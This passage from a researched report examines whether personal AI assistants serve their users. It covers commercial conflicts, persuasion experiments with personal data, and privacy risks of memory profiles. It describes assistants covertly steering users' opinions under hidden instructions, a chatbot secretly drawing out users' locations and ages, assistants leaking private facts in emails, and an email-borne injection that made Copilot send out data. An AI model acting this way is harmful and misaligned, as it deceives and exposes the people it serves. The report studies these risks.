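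Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of such companies already owe duties to shareholders. A company that relies on targeted advertising makes more money when its users spend more time on its service and reveal more about themselves. Its directors would have to serve both users and shareholders, even though the company's income depends on a conflict between their interests.

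One reply is that directors have to obey the law whatever shareholders want, so a statutory duty to users would come first. This settles the legal priority, but managers would still have a strong incentive to look for profitable ways of steering users that the duty doesn't quite cover. Lange also notes the objections that the duty would be hard to enforce at scale and that the fiduciary label might displace stronger reforms.

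Lange's own proposal is narrower. It covers assistants that people rely on over long periods, not digital platforms in general, and sets out three steps for dealing with a conflict:

1. The company eliminates the conflict if it can, for example by refusing payments from restaurants.
2. If it can't, it neutralises the conflict by shielding decisions about the assistant from commercial pressure. It could separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the assistant, let outsiders review the training, and record the reasons for its choices.
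3. If neither works, it stops the activity.

The conflict of interest is harder to neutralise in AI assistants than in finance. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice, so a client or regulator can examine each separately. When a company trains an assistant on engagement, its commercial interest becomes part of how the assistant behaves, and current methods struggle to separate the two. On Lange's account, a company that can't separate them would have to stop training on engagement.

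*Who Does Your AI Work For?* is more lenient, since it treats adequate disclosure as one acceptable response to a conflict. The book experiment gives a good reason to prefer Lange's stricter approach. The drawback of that approach is that advertising helps pay for the free service, and if it disappeared, Ruth might have to choose between a monthly fee and a weaker assistant.

### Bills and laws

Legislators have mostly worked on problems other than assistants' loyalty to their users. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of American state bills, listed 13 enacted measures by late June 2026, most of them meant to protect minors from extreme harms. One in Tennessee makes it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative. The tracker describes only one bill, North Carolina's SB 624, as creating a duty of loyalty, and records no progress on it since it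 was introduced in 2025.

Another approach is to ban particular practices. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law for legislators to adapt, would prohibit providers from selling chat logs or using them to decide whether to show someone an ad, which product to advertise, or how to present it. The ban would apparently cover even an ad for meal kits beside a conversation about recipes, because the system has to use the conversation to choose the ad.

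The draft bill defines an advertisement broadly enough to cover a paid recommendation inside a reply, so it should stop the restaurant's £4 from influencing what Ruth sees. A specific ban is also easier to enforce than a general duty, since nobody has to prove a company's motives. But the definition requires the provider and the brand to exchange a payment or other benefit, so it probably wouldn't cover a provider that steered Ruth towards its own products. The bill probably wouldn't stop a provider from training its assistant to keep adults talking either, because its limits on features that encourage compulsive use protect only minors.

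### Paying for the service or owning the model

Ruth could pay for an assistant without ads, though not every paid plan removes them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) confirms that the company shows ads only on the Free plan and the paid Go plan. People on the Free plan can also turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

A subscription gives the provider a reason to keep Ruth satisfied, which is better than a reason to sell restaurants access to her. But the provider could still take commissions on what her agent buys or favour its own products, and it still gains if she feels unable to cancel. Lange also points out that flattery arises from training on human ratings, whatever the company's business model, so the soothing assistant that slowly changed Ruth's mind about drinking could easily have been a paid one.

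She could instead run a model with published parameters on her own computer. There would then be no provider to take payments for its recommendations, train it further on her habits or raise the price. This removes more conflicts of interest than any other remedy, but she would have to maintain the system herself.

It would also leave some outside influence in place. The model would keep any tendency to flatter that it learned in training. When it searched for restaurants, it would read pages and rankings that businesses had paid to shape. Lange leaves open whether anyone would owe Ruth a fiduciary duty in this case. If the model gave her bad advice, she might have nobody to hold responsible.

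### Moving memory between providers

The longer Ruth uses an assistant, the more she loses by leaving it. Suppose that teaching a new one about her tithe, her drinking and how she likes replies written would take effort worth £60 to her. Her present provider could then make its service up to £60 worse, perhaps by recommending slightly more expensive options, before switching was worthwhile. If she could transfer the assistant's memory of her to a new provider, and switching took only £5 worth of effort, her present provider could exploit her much less.

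In March 2026 Google released a tool for importing memory from other assistants into Gemini. The tool makes it easier to leave rival assistants but not, by itself, to leave Gemini. A company has a stronger reason to import new customers' memories than to help its existing customers take theirs elsewhere. Ruth might also be moving her record from a service that already has ads to one that is preparing to introduce them.

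The People-First bill would also make leaving easier by giving users a right to download their chat logs and personal data in a form that both people and machines can read. Its definition of personal data includes inferences, so Ruth could take what her provider had concluded about her as well as what she had told it.

Some of what an assistant has learned would still be hard to move. Any language model can read written notes, but the weights in a personal reward model refer to one provider's list of qualities, and an adapter works only with the model it was trained with. Copying the data also doesn't delete the original, which matters for privacy.

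The risk of losing users deters a provider only from faults that users notice. Most readers in the book experiment didn't notice the steering, so they would have had no reason to switch.

| Remedy | Payments from other firms | Provider's own products | Training for engagement | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced duty of loyalty | Removes | Removes | Forbids, but hard to separate out | Mostly leaves |
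| Ban on ads based on chats | Mostly removes | Leaves | Leaves, for adults | Reduces, if users can take their data |
| Paying for the service | Removes ads on some plans; may leave commissions | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Running one's own model | Removes, except on the websites it reads | Removes | Leaves habits from the original training | Mostly removes |
| Moving memory | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces |

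Hidden steering is easier to detect from inside the company. An auditor with access to the system could send it the same shopping requests with the payments in place and with them removed. Suppose paid products came out on top 41% of the time with payments and 22% without, which is roughly the gap between hidden persuasion and ordinary search in the experiment. About 100 requests under each condition would be enough to detect that difference by the usual statistical standards. Ruth can't run this test because she can't switch the payments off.

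## Does knowing a person help an AI change that person's mind?

In the book experiment, a pitch tailored to the reader was the only kind of praise that clearly predicted the choice of a sponsored book. This points to a risk in personal alignment itself, because the information an assistant uses to serve Ruth might also help it change her opinions.

Suppose Ruth supports a higher tax on alcohol, and whoever controls her assistant wants her to oppose it. Any good language model could argue that such taxes fall hardest on the poor. A model with her profile could put this in one blunt sentence and add that the families her church supports would pay the most. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) calls a system that automatically targets each person's vulnerabilities a "manipulation machine".

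Only part of that power would come from knowing Ruth, since a default assistant could make the argument about the poor too. The part that bears on personal alignment is

gain from personal data = shift with the data − shift with the same persuader without it

If an AI with people's profiles moves their views 9 points on a 100-point scale, and the same AI without the profiles moves them 8, the profiles add 1 point. Without the second group, a researcher could credit the profiles with all 9 points. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a series of political experiments in which personalisation at first looked like the most effective strategy. When the researchers added a group that received unpersonalised replies, they found no significant difference between the personalised and unpersonalised groups.

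### Persuasion without a profile

Language models can persuade people they have no information about. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss politics with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points. In one of the experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

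A written message can also change people's views. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written texts moved readers' views on various policies by 9.74 points out of 100. Telling readers that an AI wrote the text made no significant difference.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders, using models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found no overall difference. Only one of the 12 involved an AI with personal data, and it came from a GPT-4 debate experiment that some later papers have described incorrectly.

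### What the 81.2% compares

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment by a team that included two of the researchers behind the book experiment. The team recruited 900 people for 600 debates. Each participant spent about ten minutes debating either another person or GPT-4 on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Software assigned sides at random. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

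The researchers compared each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data:

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% therefore reflects two changes at once, from a human to GPT-4 and from no data to some. Dividing the two odds ratios for GPT-4 isolates the effect of the data:

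1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.487

Personal data raised GPT-4's odds of persuading someone by an estimated 48.7% (confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%). The original article reported this difference as statistically significant. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) explain that this was a calculation error and the difference is not significant (P = 0.07). They now advise caution in crediting the advantage to personalisation alone.

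The best estimate of personal data's effect is still large after the correction, but 150 debates for each kind of opponent were too few to determine whether the data helps. The result therefore does not show that personal data is useless.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) first describes the figure correctly, as a comparison between personalised GPT-4 and a human who had no personal data. It later calls the figure an 81.2% increase in the probability of persuasion with personalisation. But the figure refers to odds, and an 81.2% increase in the odds raises a probability of 50% to only 64.4%. The figure also includes the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. The team used it to plan an experiment with 835 people, in which GPT-4's personalised texts moved readers no more than a neutral text did.

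### Small gains and null results

Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to measure much smaller gains. They tried three ways of using personal data:

- They gave the model the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it.
- They trained models on conversations that included this information along with nine demographic and political facts.
- They trained a reward model to use all this data to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

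Personalisation added 0.43 points of persuasion on average, about a twentieth of the 8.34 points that models achieved with the basic instruction. No personalisation method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Telling models to use facts and evidence added more than five times as much as personalisation did on average. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further 0.30 points, so personal data was worth about as much as one or two more claims. The claims did not have to be true to persuade, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

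If the same holds for Ruth's assistant, deleting her profile would do little to protect her from it. A rule against using the assistant to push any political position would protect her more.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) expected tailored messages to persuade people more than generic ones, and conversations to persuade them more than either (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*). In two experiments with about 3,700 Americans, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or schools. The approaches moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and tailored messages did no better than generic ones. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43 points, and the result is consistent with the small positive effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political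 microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) also found no significant advantage for tailored messages.

*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in real advertising. The study ran AI-written ads on Meta's platforms and tailored them to four demographic groups. Tailoring did not significantly increase engagement, and some tailored versions reduced it. People's stated preferences in surveys sometimes differed from their responses to the live ads.

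Tailoring can even make an AI less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people whether to approve an expert-recommended budget for a flood barrier in a fictional city. GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same arguments for everyone. In some conversations, it said it would explain them through the person's job, studies or hobbies. This made it less persuasive than a plain, neutral version. Adding a warm tone to the tailored version undid the loss but did not make it more persuasive than the plain one. With every version, most people who had first approved the budget then rejected it.

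### The cost of a wrong profile

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, tested the effect of tailoring a message to someone unlike its reader. Americans read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities, some written by people and some by GPT-4.5, and could donate any part of a ten-cent bonus. Some posts were generic, and others were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. The rest were tailored to someone very different, so a religious, conservative older man might see an appeal meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

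In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly personalised posts raised no more than generic ones, while wrongly personalised posts did worst. In the second, with 642 people, correctly personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, generic posts 11.1% and wrongly personalised posts 11.0%. This gain was statistically significant but came to only about a quarter of a cent per post.

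GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, so the different results must come from the new human-written posts, the new readers or chance. In the second experiment, readers rated the AI's generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its correctly personalised posts 4.93 and its wrongly personalised posts 4.55. If the experiment had compared only right and wrong profiles, the penalty for wrong profiles would have looked like a benefit of using personal data.

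In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people were willing to give slightly more to politicians whose AI-written messages matched their own ideology. The study compared liberal messages with conservative ones, so it does not show whether a matching message would work better than a good neutral one.

Mistakes in Ruth's profile could therefore make her harder to persuade. An appeal written for a wine lover with no religion might well do worse with her than a generic one.

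### Signals from the body

Some personal data is harder to withhold. For *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset and hold four short conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In two conversations, the model received measures of how much their heart rate and pupil size varied.

Participants did not know about this during the first two conversations. They rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side when it had the signals. Opinions moved at least one point in that direction in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

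However, whenever the model received the signals, it was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. In those conversations, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% in the others. The model may have been more persuasive because it argued more firmly, rather than because it had information about the person's body. To distinguish these explanations, the experiment would have needed a group in which the model got the same instructions with somebody else's signals.

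After the researchers told participants about the sensing, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points. They always disclosed it halfway through, so participants may also have been getting used to the chatbot or tired of it. The researchers found no clear evidence that disclosure reduced the effect on opinions. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of political ads tailored to personality.

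### Why the results differ

Many of the experiments gave the AI very little personal information. A persuader who knows only Ruth's age, gender and education knows nothing about her resolution to drink less. Yazan and colleagues cite Teeny and Matz's argument that tailoring to such facts should not work when people don't care about those facts, and that tailoring to personality or moral outlook would work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree that their null result does not rule out a benefit from tailoring, and say the result may be a lower bound.

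But limited data can't be the whole explanation. Some of the models in the *Levers* experiments received participants' reasons for their opinions, which should be more useful in an argument than their ages, but the gain was still below a point.

Tailoring also often changes an argument's presentation more than its content. Argyle and colleagues compared one-sentence summaries of GPT-4's arguments and found that the generic and tailored messages largely made the same case. Mentioning Ruth's church may make the point about poor families more vivid, but a strong generic argument already includes that point.

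A profile might be more useful if it helped the AI choose the argument that Ruth finds hardest to answer. *MERIT* (2026) proposes a memory for insurance sales conversations with personas, which are character profiles that stand in for customers. The memory records how each persona negotiates and how strongly logical, emotional and credibility-based appeals have moved it. Success with personas would not show that such a record helps with real customers.

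Trust might matter too. Most participants in these experiments were talking to an unfamiliar chatbot, while Ruth may have relied on her assistant for months. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a model for relationship advice once a day for five days. The model had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile from a detailed survey for another, and no personal information for a third.

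After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined than the third group to accept the model's advice. The gap later narrowed, especially for the survey group. But on the first day, the memory group's model had no memories to use, only instructions to personalise its replies, and those instructions may have put people off. Personalisation also did not make people feel closer to the model. The model gave advice rather than arguing for a position, so the study does not show whether it could have changed people's opinions.

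### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The experiments may also have been too short. Petrova reports that personalisation might work much better over months or years (*How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, 2026). Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested whether persuasion builds up over time (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026).

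The researchers built their own assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After the first four weeks, the assistant spent eight weeks covertly arguing against 1,422 users' views on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It had hidden instructions to mention the subject briefly and only when it fitted naturally. The other users had the ordinary assistant. At the end, 632 of them were assigned to one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, and about four in five of those assigned took part.

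Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion would shift the result by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the open conversation would shift it by an estimated 21 points.

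The covert assistant had few opportunities to persuade. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered it, even though the team had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect. Among people the covert arguments reached, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, but their views changed no more than other users' did. The weekly surveys showed no clear build-up in the effect.

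Users noticed something, too. Those with the covert persuader rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

These results make it less likely that small effects in short experiments would add up to large ones. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of personal data, because the researchers did not vary how much of it the assistant had. In every group, they asked participants who already used AI to bring a profile from their previous assistant. The hidden instructions depended on only one fact about each user, their existing view of basic income.

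Politics also comes up less often than the subjects people want help with. Abortion appeared in 0.04% of the conversations, while everyday questions about money and work appeared in 4.5%. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. A hidden instruction to present social media favourably moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. Ruth regularly asks her assistant about her budget and her Friday evenings, so a provider that wanted to influence her on those subjects would have regular chances to do so.

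### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a real profile, built over months of use, makes an assistant better at changing the user's opinions. Velez and colleagues studied persuasion over time but did not vary the profile. Akbulut and colleagues varied it, but only for five days and without trying to persuade anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalised persuasion, but used information participants supplied for the experiment.

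A suitable experiment would recruit people who had used one assistant for perhaps a year and agreed to let researchers use its memory of them. Researchers would randomly assign them to one of four conversations about the same policy:

- The assistant stays neutral.
- It argues against their view without a profile.
- It argues against their view with their own profile.
- It argues against their view with the profile of a similar person.

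Comparing the second and third groups shows how much the profile helps, and the fourth group repeats the earlier check with a stranger's profile. The researchers could ask the opinion questions again months later to see whether any change lasted.

The number of participants depends on how small a gain is worth detecting. By the usual statistical standards, each group needs

n = 2 × 7.84 × s² / d²

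people, where d is the gain and s is the remaining variation in people's answers after accounting for their earlier ones. The results of Velez and colleagues' open conversations imply that s is about 0.49. Suppose that persuasion without a profile again moves opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. If a profile made it a quarter more effective, d would be 0.09 and about 465 people per group would be enough. If it added only a twentieth, roughly the gain in the *Levers* experiments, each group would need about 11,600. An experiment of the smaller size could therefore reveal whether a long-term profile is much more dangerous than the thin data in earlier studies, but it would probably miss a gain as small as theirs.

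## What are the dangers of an assistant that knows its user intimately?

Even if a profile does little to make an assistant more persuasive, it can hurt the user when other people see it. If Ruth's profile mentions her drinking, for example, her manager could hold it against her, and an insurer could charge her more.

### What a profile holds

Ruth told her assistant some of what is in her profile, such as her resolution to drink less. The assistant inferred other parts. For example, it might infer from her questions about late rent that she is short of money.

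The rest comes from accounts and devices Ruth has connected. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), people choose whether the company's agent may only read their email or also send it. Gear Live's *Meta’s Muse Wants Your Inbox, Your Calendar, and a Card on File* (2026) points out that using the agent as Meta intends means handing over a calendar, smart home accounts and a payment card too. Ruth's calendar would show when she goes to church, her card would show the wine bar, and her lights would show when she got home. Her inbox also holds other people's secrets, such as a friend's email about a miscarriage, which the friend never agreed to share with an AI company.

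ChatGPT's first memory function, from 2024, kept a list of separate notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer system in which a background process combines many conversations into a summary and revises it over time, for example by changing the description of a trip from planned to past. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with sections on topics such as work, hobbies and travel.

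Companies market an assistant's intimate knowledge of its user as a way of being known. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, objects that a friend forgets things and checks whether they have understood, while a log stores a system's interpretation of what someone meant.

### What ChatGPT stored about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) was the first close look at these records. The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had each held at least 100 conversations with it. The users requested copies of their data from OpenAI and donated them to the study. The histories of 65 users contained a total of 2,050 memories.

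The team searched the message before each memory for phrases such as "remember" or "note that" and found one in only 84 cases, so ChatGPT created 96% of the memories without an explicit request. This was consistent with OpenAI's help pages, which said that ChatGPT might save useful details unasked. But the pages also said that the company trained it not to save sensitive information on its own initiative. About 7% of the memories contained data that European law gives extra protection, such as health or religion, and 35% of participants had health information stored.

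The AI model GPT-4o labelled the memories. It found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28% of them, but this figure is rough because the model agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on this question. It also found psychological insights in 52% of the memories, and agreed with the annotators on that question 93% of the time.

Most of these "psychological insights" were less sinister than the term sounds. Nearly three-quarters recorded a desire, which would include Ruth's wish to drink less. An assistant needs some record of this kind to serve her values, so a rule against storing anything psychological would defeat much of the purpose of personal alignment.

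Most of the memories were accurate. An AI judge rated 77% as things the user had said, directly or in other words, and another 14% as logical inferences. It found little or no support for the remaining 9%, although some of those may have come from uploaded files the judge could not see. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, repeated the exercise with 7,051 memory records from 766 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They found that ChatGPT had created 95% of the records without being asked. They also report health disclosures in 41% of the records. This seems inconsistent with their risk scores, which put 82% of the same records in a category for text with no personal health data, so the true share may be closer to 18%.

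Both studies describe the older list of notes. By September 2026, users could no longer see individual entries by default, and Zaman and Hoque could not find them in the data OpenAI lets people download. Outsiders would now find it harder to repeat either study.

### Facts that the user never stated

A profile can also contain things its user never mentioned. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight traits, including age, income and place of residence. One person had complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 named Melbourne as the person's city because this traffic manoeuvre is associated with it.

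The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labour. But the researchers could not ask the Reddit users, so they counted a guess as right if it matched what they had concluded from the same profile. The test therefore covered only traits that a careful person could work out. Removing personal details with standard anonymisation software did not prevent the guesses, because slang and context remained.

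For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people who had also filled in a survey, so they could check a model's guesses against true answers. After removing every message in which someone openly stated a trait such as age or religion, they asked Llama 3.3, an open model, to guess three traits. The scores below are F1 scores, which penalise both wrong guesses and missed cases, and 1 is perfect.

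| Trait | Llama's guesses | Always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age group | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Country was easy to infer partly because Brazilians write in Portuguese. When the model got a user's country or gender right, it typically needed only the first 5% of their messages. Llama 3.3 is well behind the best current models, which could probably infer more.

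The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to attribute technical questions to men and fluent English to Americans. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Such guesses take away the privacy of people who fit the stereotypes and may give others a false profile. If Ruth asks for help with a spreadsheet formula, any company that uses these guesses could record her as a young man.

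### How a profile gets out

Even if no one breaks in, the provider itself can use the profile. Meta says that Muse does not share conversations with its advertising systems, and that users can opt out of having their interactions train its models. However, since December 2025 Meta has used conversations with its other assistant, Meta AI, to personalise advertisements in most regions. Ruth would have to notice which assistant she was using to know whether her conversations could be used this way.

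Employees and contractors may read conversations too. In August 2025, Business Insider reported that contractors who reviewed chats with Meta AI had seen users' names, phone numbers and photographs. These reviews help companies find bad replies, but few users expect a stranger to read what they confide to an assistant.

Courts can require companies to keep chats that users have deleted. In May 2025, a judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have erased. That requirement ended in September, but later orders made the company give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Zaman and Garimella's results show how much a collection of such chats can still reveal about the people in it.

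Police can ask for a particular person's records. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known American search warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, in an investigation of child abuse websites. Most people would support that search, but a government that prosecutes people for having an abortion or belonging to a banned church could use the same legal route, and an assistant's profile of a user would save investigators a lot of work.

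Companies also leave data exposed by accident. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found an open database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories, and anyone could read them without a password.

### Telling the wrong person

An assistant can also reveal Ruth's private information while doing what she asked. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum describes privacy as contextual integrity, meaning that information flows in ways that suit its setting. Ruth might tell her doctor how much she drinks, but her assistant should not mention it in an email to a colleague who is booking the office dinner.

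In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote memories for ten invented people, then added three notes pointing to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, Judaism or debt. Five current models answered routine messages, such as one about a hotel booking, on these people's behalf. A separate model then read only each reply and guessed the sender's private traits.

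The researchers counted a leak only when the assistant could complete the task without the sensitive fact. They also subtracted the rate at which the guesser named the trait when the notes were absent. The last two columns show the results when they told the assistants not to overshare.

| Model | Stated outright | Correctly guessed | Stated, with instruction | Guessed, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
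| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

With the instruction, three of the models almost never named the sensitive fact, but they still left clues. For example, an assistant might ask a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, and the hotel could guess that the guest has diabetes. Giving GPT-6.1 Sol more time to reason did not reliably help.

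These rates are a worst case because each model answered every message five times, and one revealing reply was enough to count. For GPT-6.1 Sol with the instruction, the chance that any single reply reveals the user's secret is between about 5% and 21%. The guesser was also deliberately looking for secrets, unlike most hotel clerks. But many recipients now have assistants that read all their mail, and a user sends far more than five messages.

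A recipient can also guess wrong. In the experiment, requests for non-alcoholic drinks were among the clues to both pregnancy and Islam. If Ruth's assistant asks for an alcohol-free menu, the office may decide that she is pregnant.

### Outsiders who trick the agent

Real products can be vulnerable to the email hijacking that Gwern worries about. In June 2025, the firm Aim Security described one such flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's files and email. A single incoming email could have made Copilot send out private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

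Developers have made such attacks much less likely to work. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that attacks on its browser agent succeeded in 23.6% of tests without special safeguards. By November it reported about 1% for a newer model, on a different set of attacks. Even a 1% success rate is worrying, because an attacker can send the same email to a million people and gains more from each success when the assistant has a fuller profile of its user.

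A chatbot may itself be designed to extract personal information. Staab and colleagues simulated one that made friendly conversation while following a hidden instruction to draw out where its users lived and how old they were. Even if Ruth's own assistant is entirely loyal, it might talk to a chatbot like that while arranging her holiday.

### What the protections stop

The simplest protection is to let users read their profile and delete parts of it. ChatGPT users can read and correct their memory summary. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that they can also see which information shaped an answer, and edit or delete it. But a summary leaves things out, and deleting a line from it does not delete the chats it came from.

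Deleting a sensitive label from an assistant's notes may do little to prevent leaks. Huang and colleagues removed the names of conditions from the notes but left the surrounding details, such as a purchase of insulin. When GPT-6.1 Sol was instructed not to overshare, removing the names lowered its leak rate only from 21.0% to 20.6%. To keep her resolution private, Ruth would have to delete her orders for alcohol-free beer as well as the note about the resolution.

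Every deletion also makes the assistant less useful. In OpenAI's example, a photographer asks what they need to buy for an underwater flash. With memory, ChatGPT recommends a part that fits their camera, instead of giving a long checklist and leaving them to work out which parts fit together.

Dash and colleagues propose removing the personal element from a message before it reaches the provider. Their software turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the rewritten messages no longer tied the sensitive fact to the user. This works well for factual questions, but an assistant that receives only general questions can't learn that Ruth is trying to drink less, so it might suggest the wine bar on Friday.

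Processing data on the user's own device keeps the profile from the provider, its staff and anyone who breaks into its servers, though police could still seize the phone. It also means using a weaker model. Zaman and Hoque recommend local processing for sensitive health questions, but the 70-billion-parameter model in their own study needed a computing cluster, and a phone can run only much smaller ones. They also suggest a compromise where a small program on the phone hides names, places and diagnoses before the request goes to a large model.

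Secure hardware, like the tamper-proof servers in Gwern's plan, avoids that drawback because a large model can run on a company's server. The data stays encrypted except inside a sealed area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes such a system for tasks like summarising unread messages. In May 2026 the company used it for Incognito Chat, a private mode for Meta AI. An analysis from the Cross-Border Data Forum calls this the most significant structural change in consumer chatbot privacy in two years, because the protection comes from the hardware's design rather than a contractual promise.

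Incognito Chat protects Ruth's secrets by deleting conversations by default, but a personal agent needs a memory. In September 2026, Meta's policies barred the company from looking at people's Muse data, though it was still technically able to. Meta said that later in the year it would introduce a "Confidential VM", which would encrypt the agent's whole virtual machine, including its memory, with a key that only the user holds. This is the private mode that Zuckerberg promised in Meta's August essay.

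If it works as described, Ruth could have both a detailed profile and a provider that can't read it. But she might lose the profile if she lost the key. Meta would also find it harder to notice a user like Colin planning an attack. The hardware is vulnerable too, since researchers with physical access to servers have extracted keys from secure processors made by Intel and AMD. Governments can also object. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from British customers after the government demanded access to encrypted data.

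Encryption doesn't stop an assistant from revealing private information in an email it sends. Huang and colleagues suggest giving the assistant only the memories a task requires, having a second model remove clues from the draft, and asking the user before sending anything revealing. Simply telling GPT-6.1 Sol not to overshare barely changed how often it met all the user's stated requirements, which fell from 95.1% of replies to 94.8%. This measure doesn't count unrequested kindnesses, such as asking about a fridge, which a discreet assistant might omit.

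| Protection | Provider and its staff | Courts and police | Breach at the provider | Wrong recipient or tricked agent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting and deleting | Limits what they can use | Works only before an order to preserve data | Limits the damage | Limits what can leak | More generic replies |
| Processing on the device | Stops | Stops requests to the provider, not seizure of the device | Stops | Leaves | A weaker model |
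| Incognito Chat | Stops | Mostly stops | Mostly stops | Little to leak, since it keeps no memory | No lasting memory |
| Confidential VM (promised) | Should stop | Should stop requests to the provider | Should mostly stop | Leaves | Harder to detect misuse |
| Filtering memories and drafts | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces | Fewer thoughtful extras |

### Legal rights over inferences

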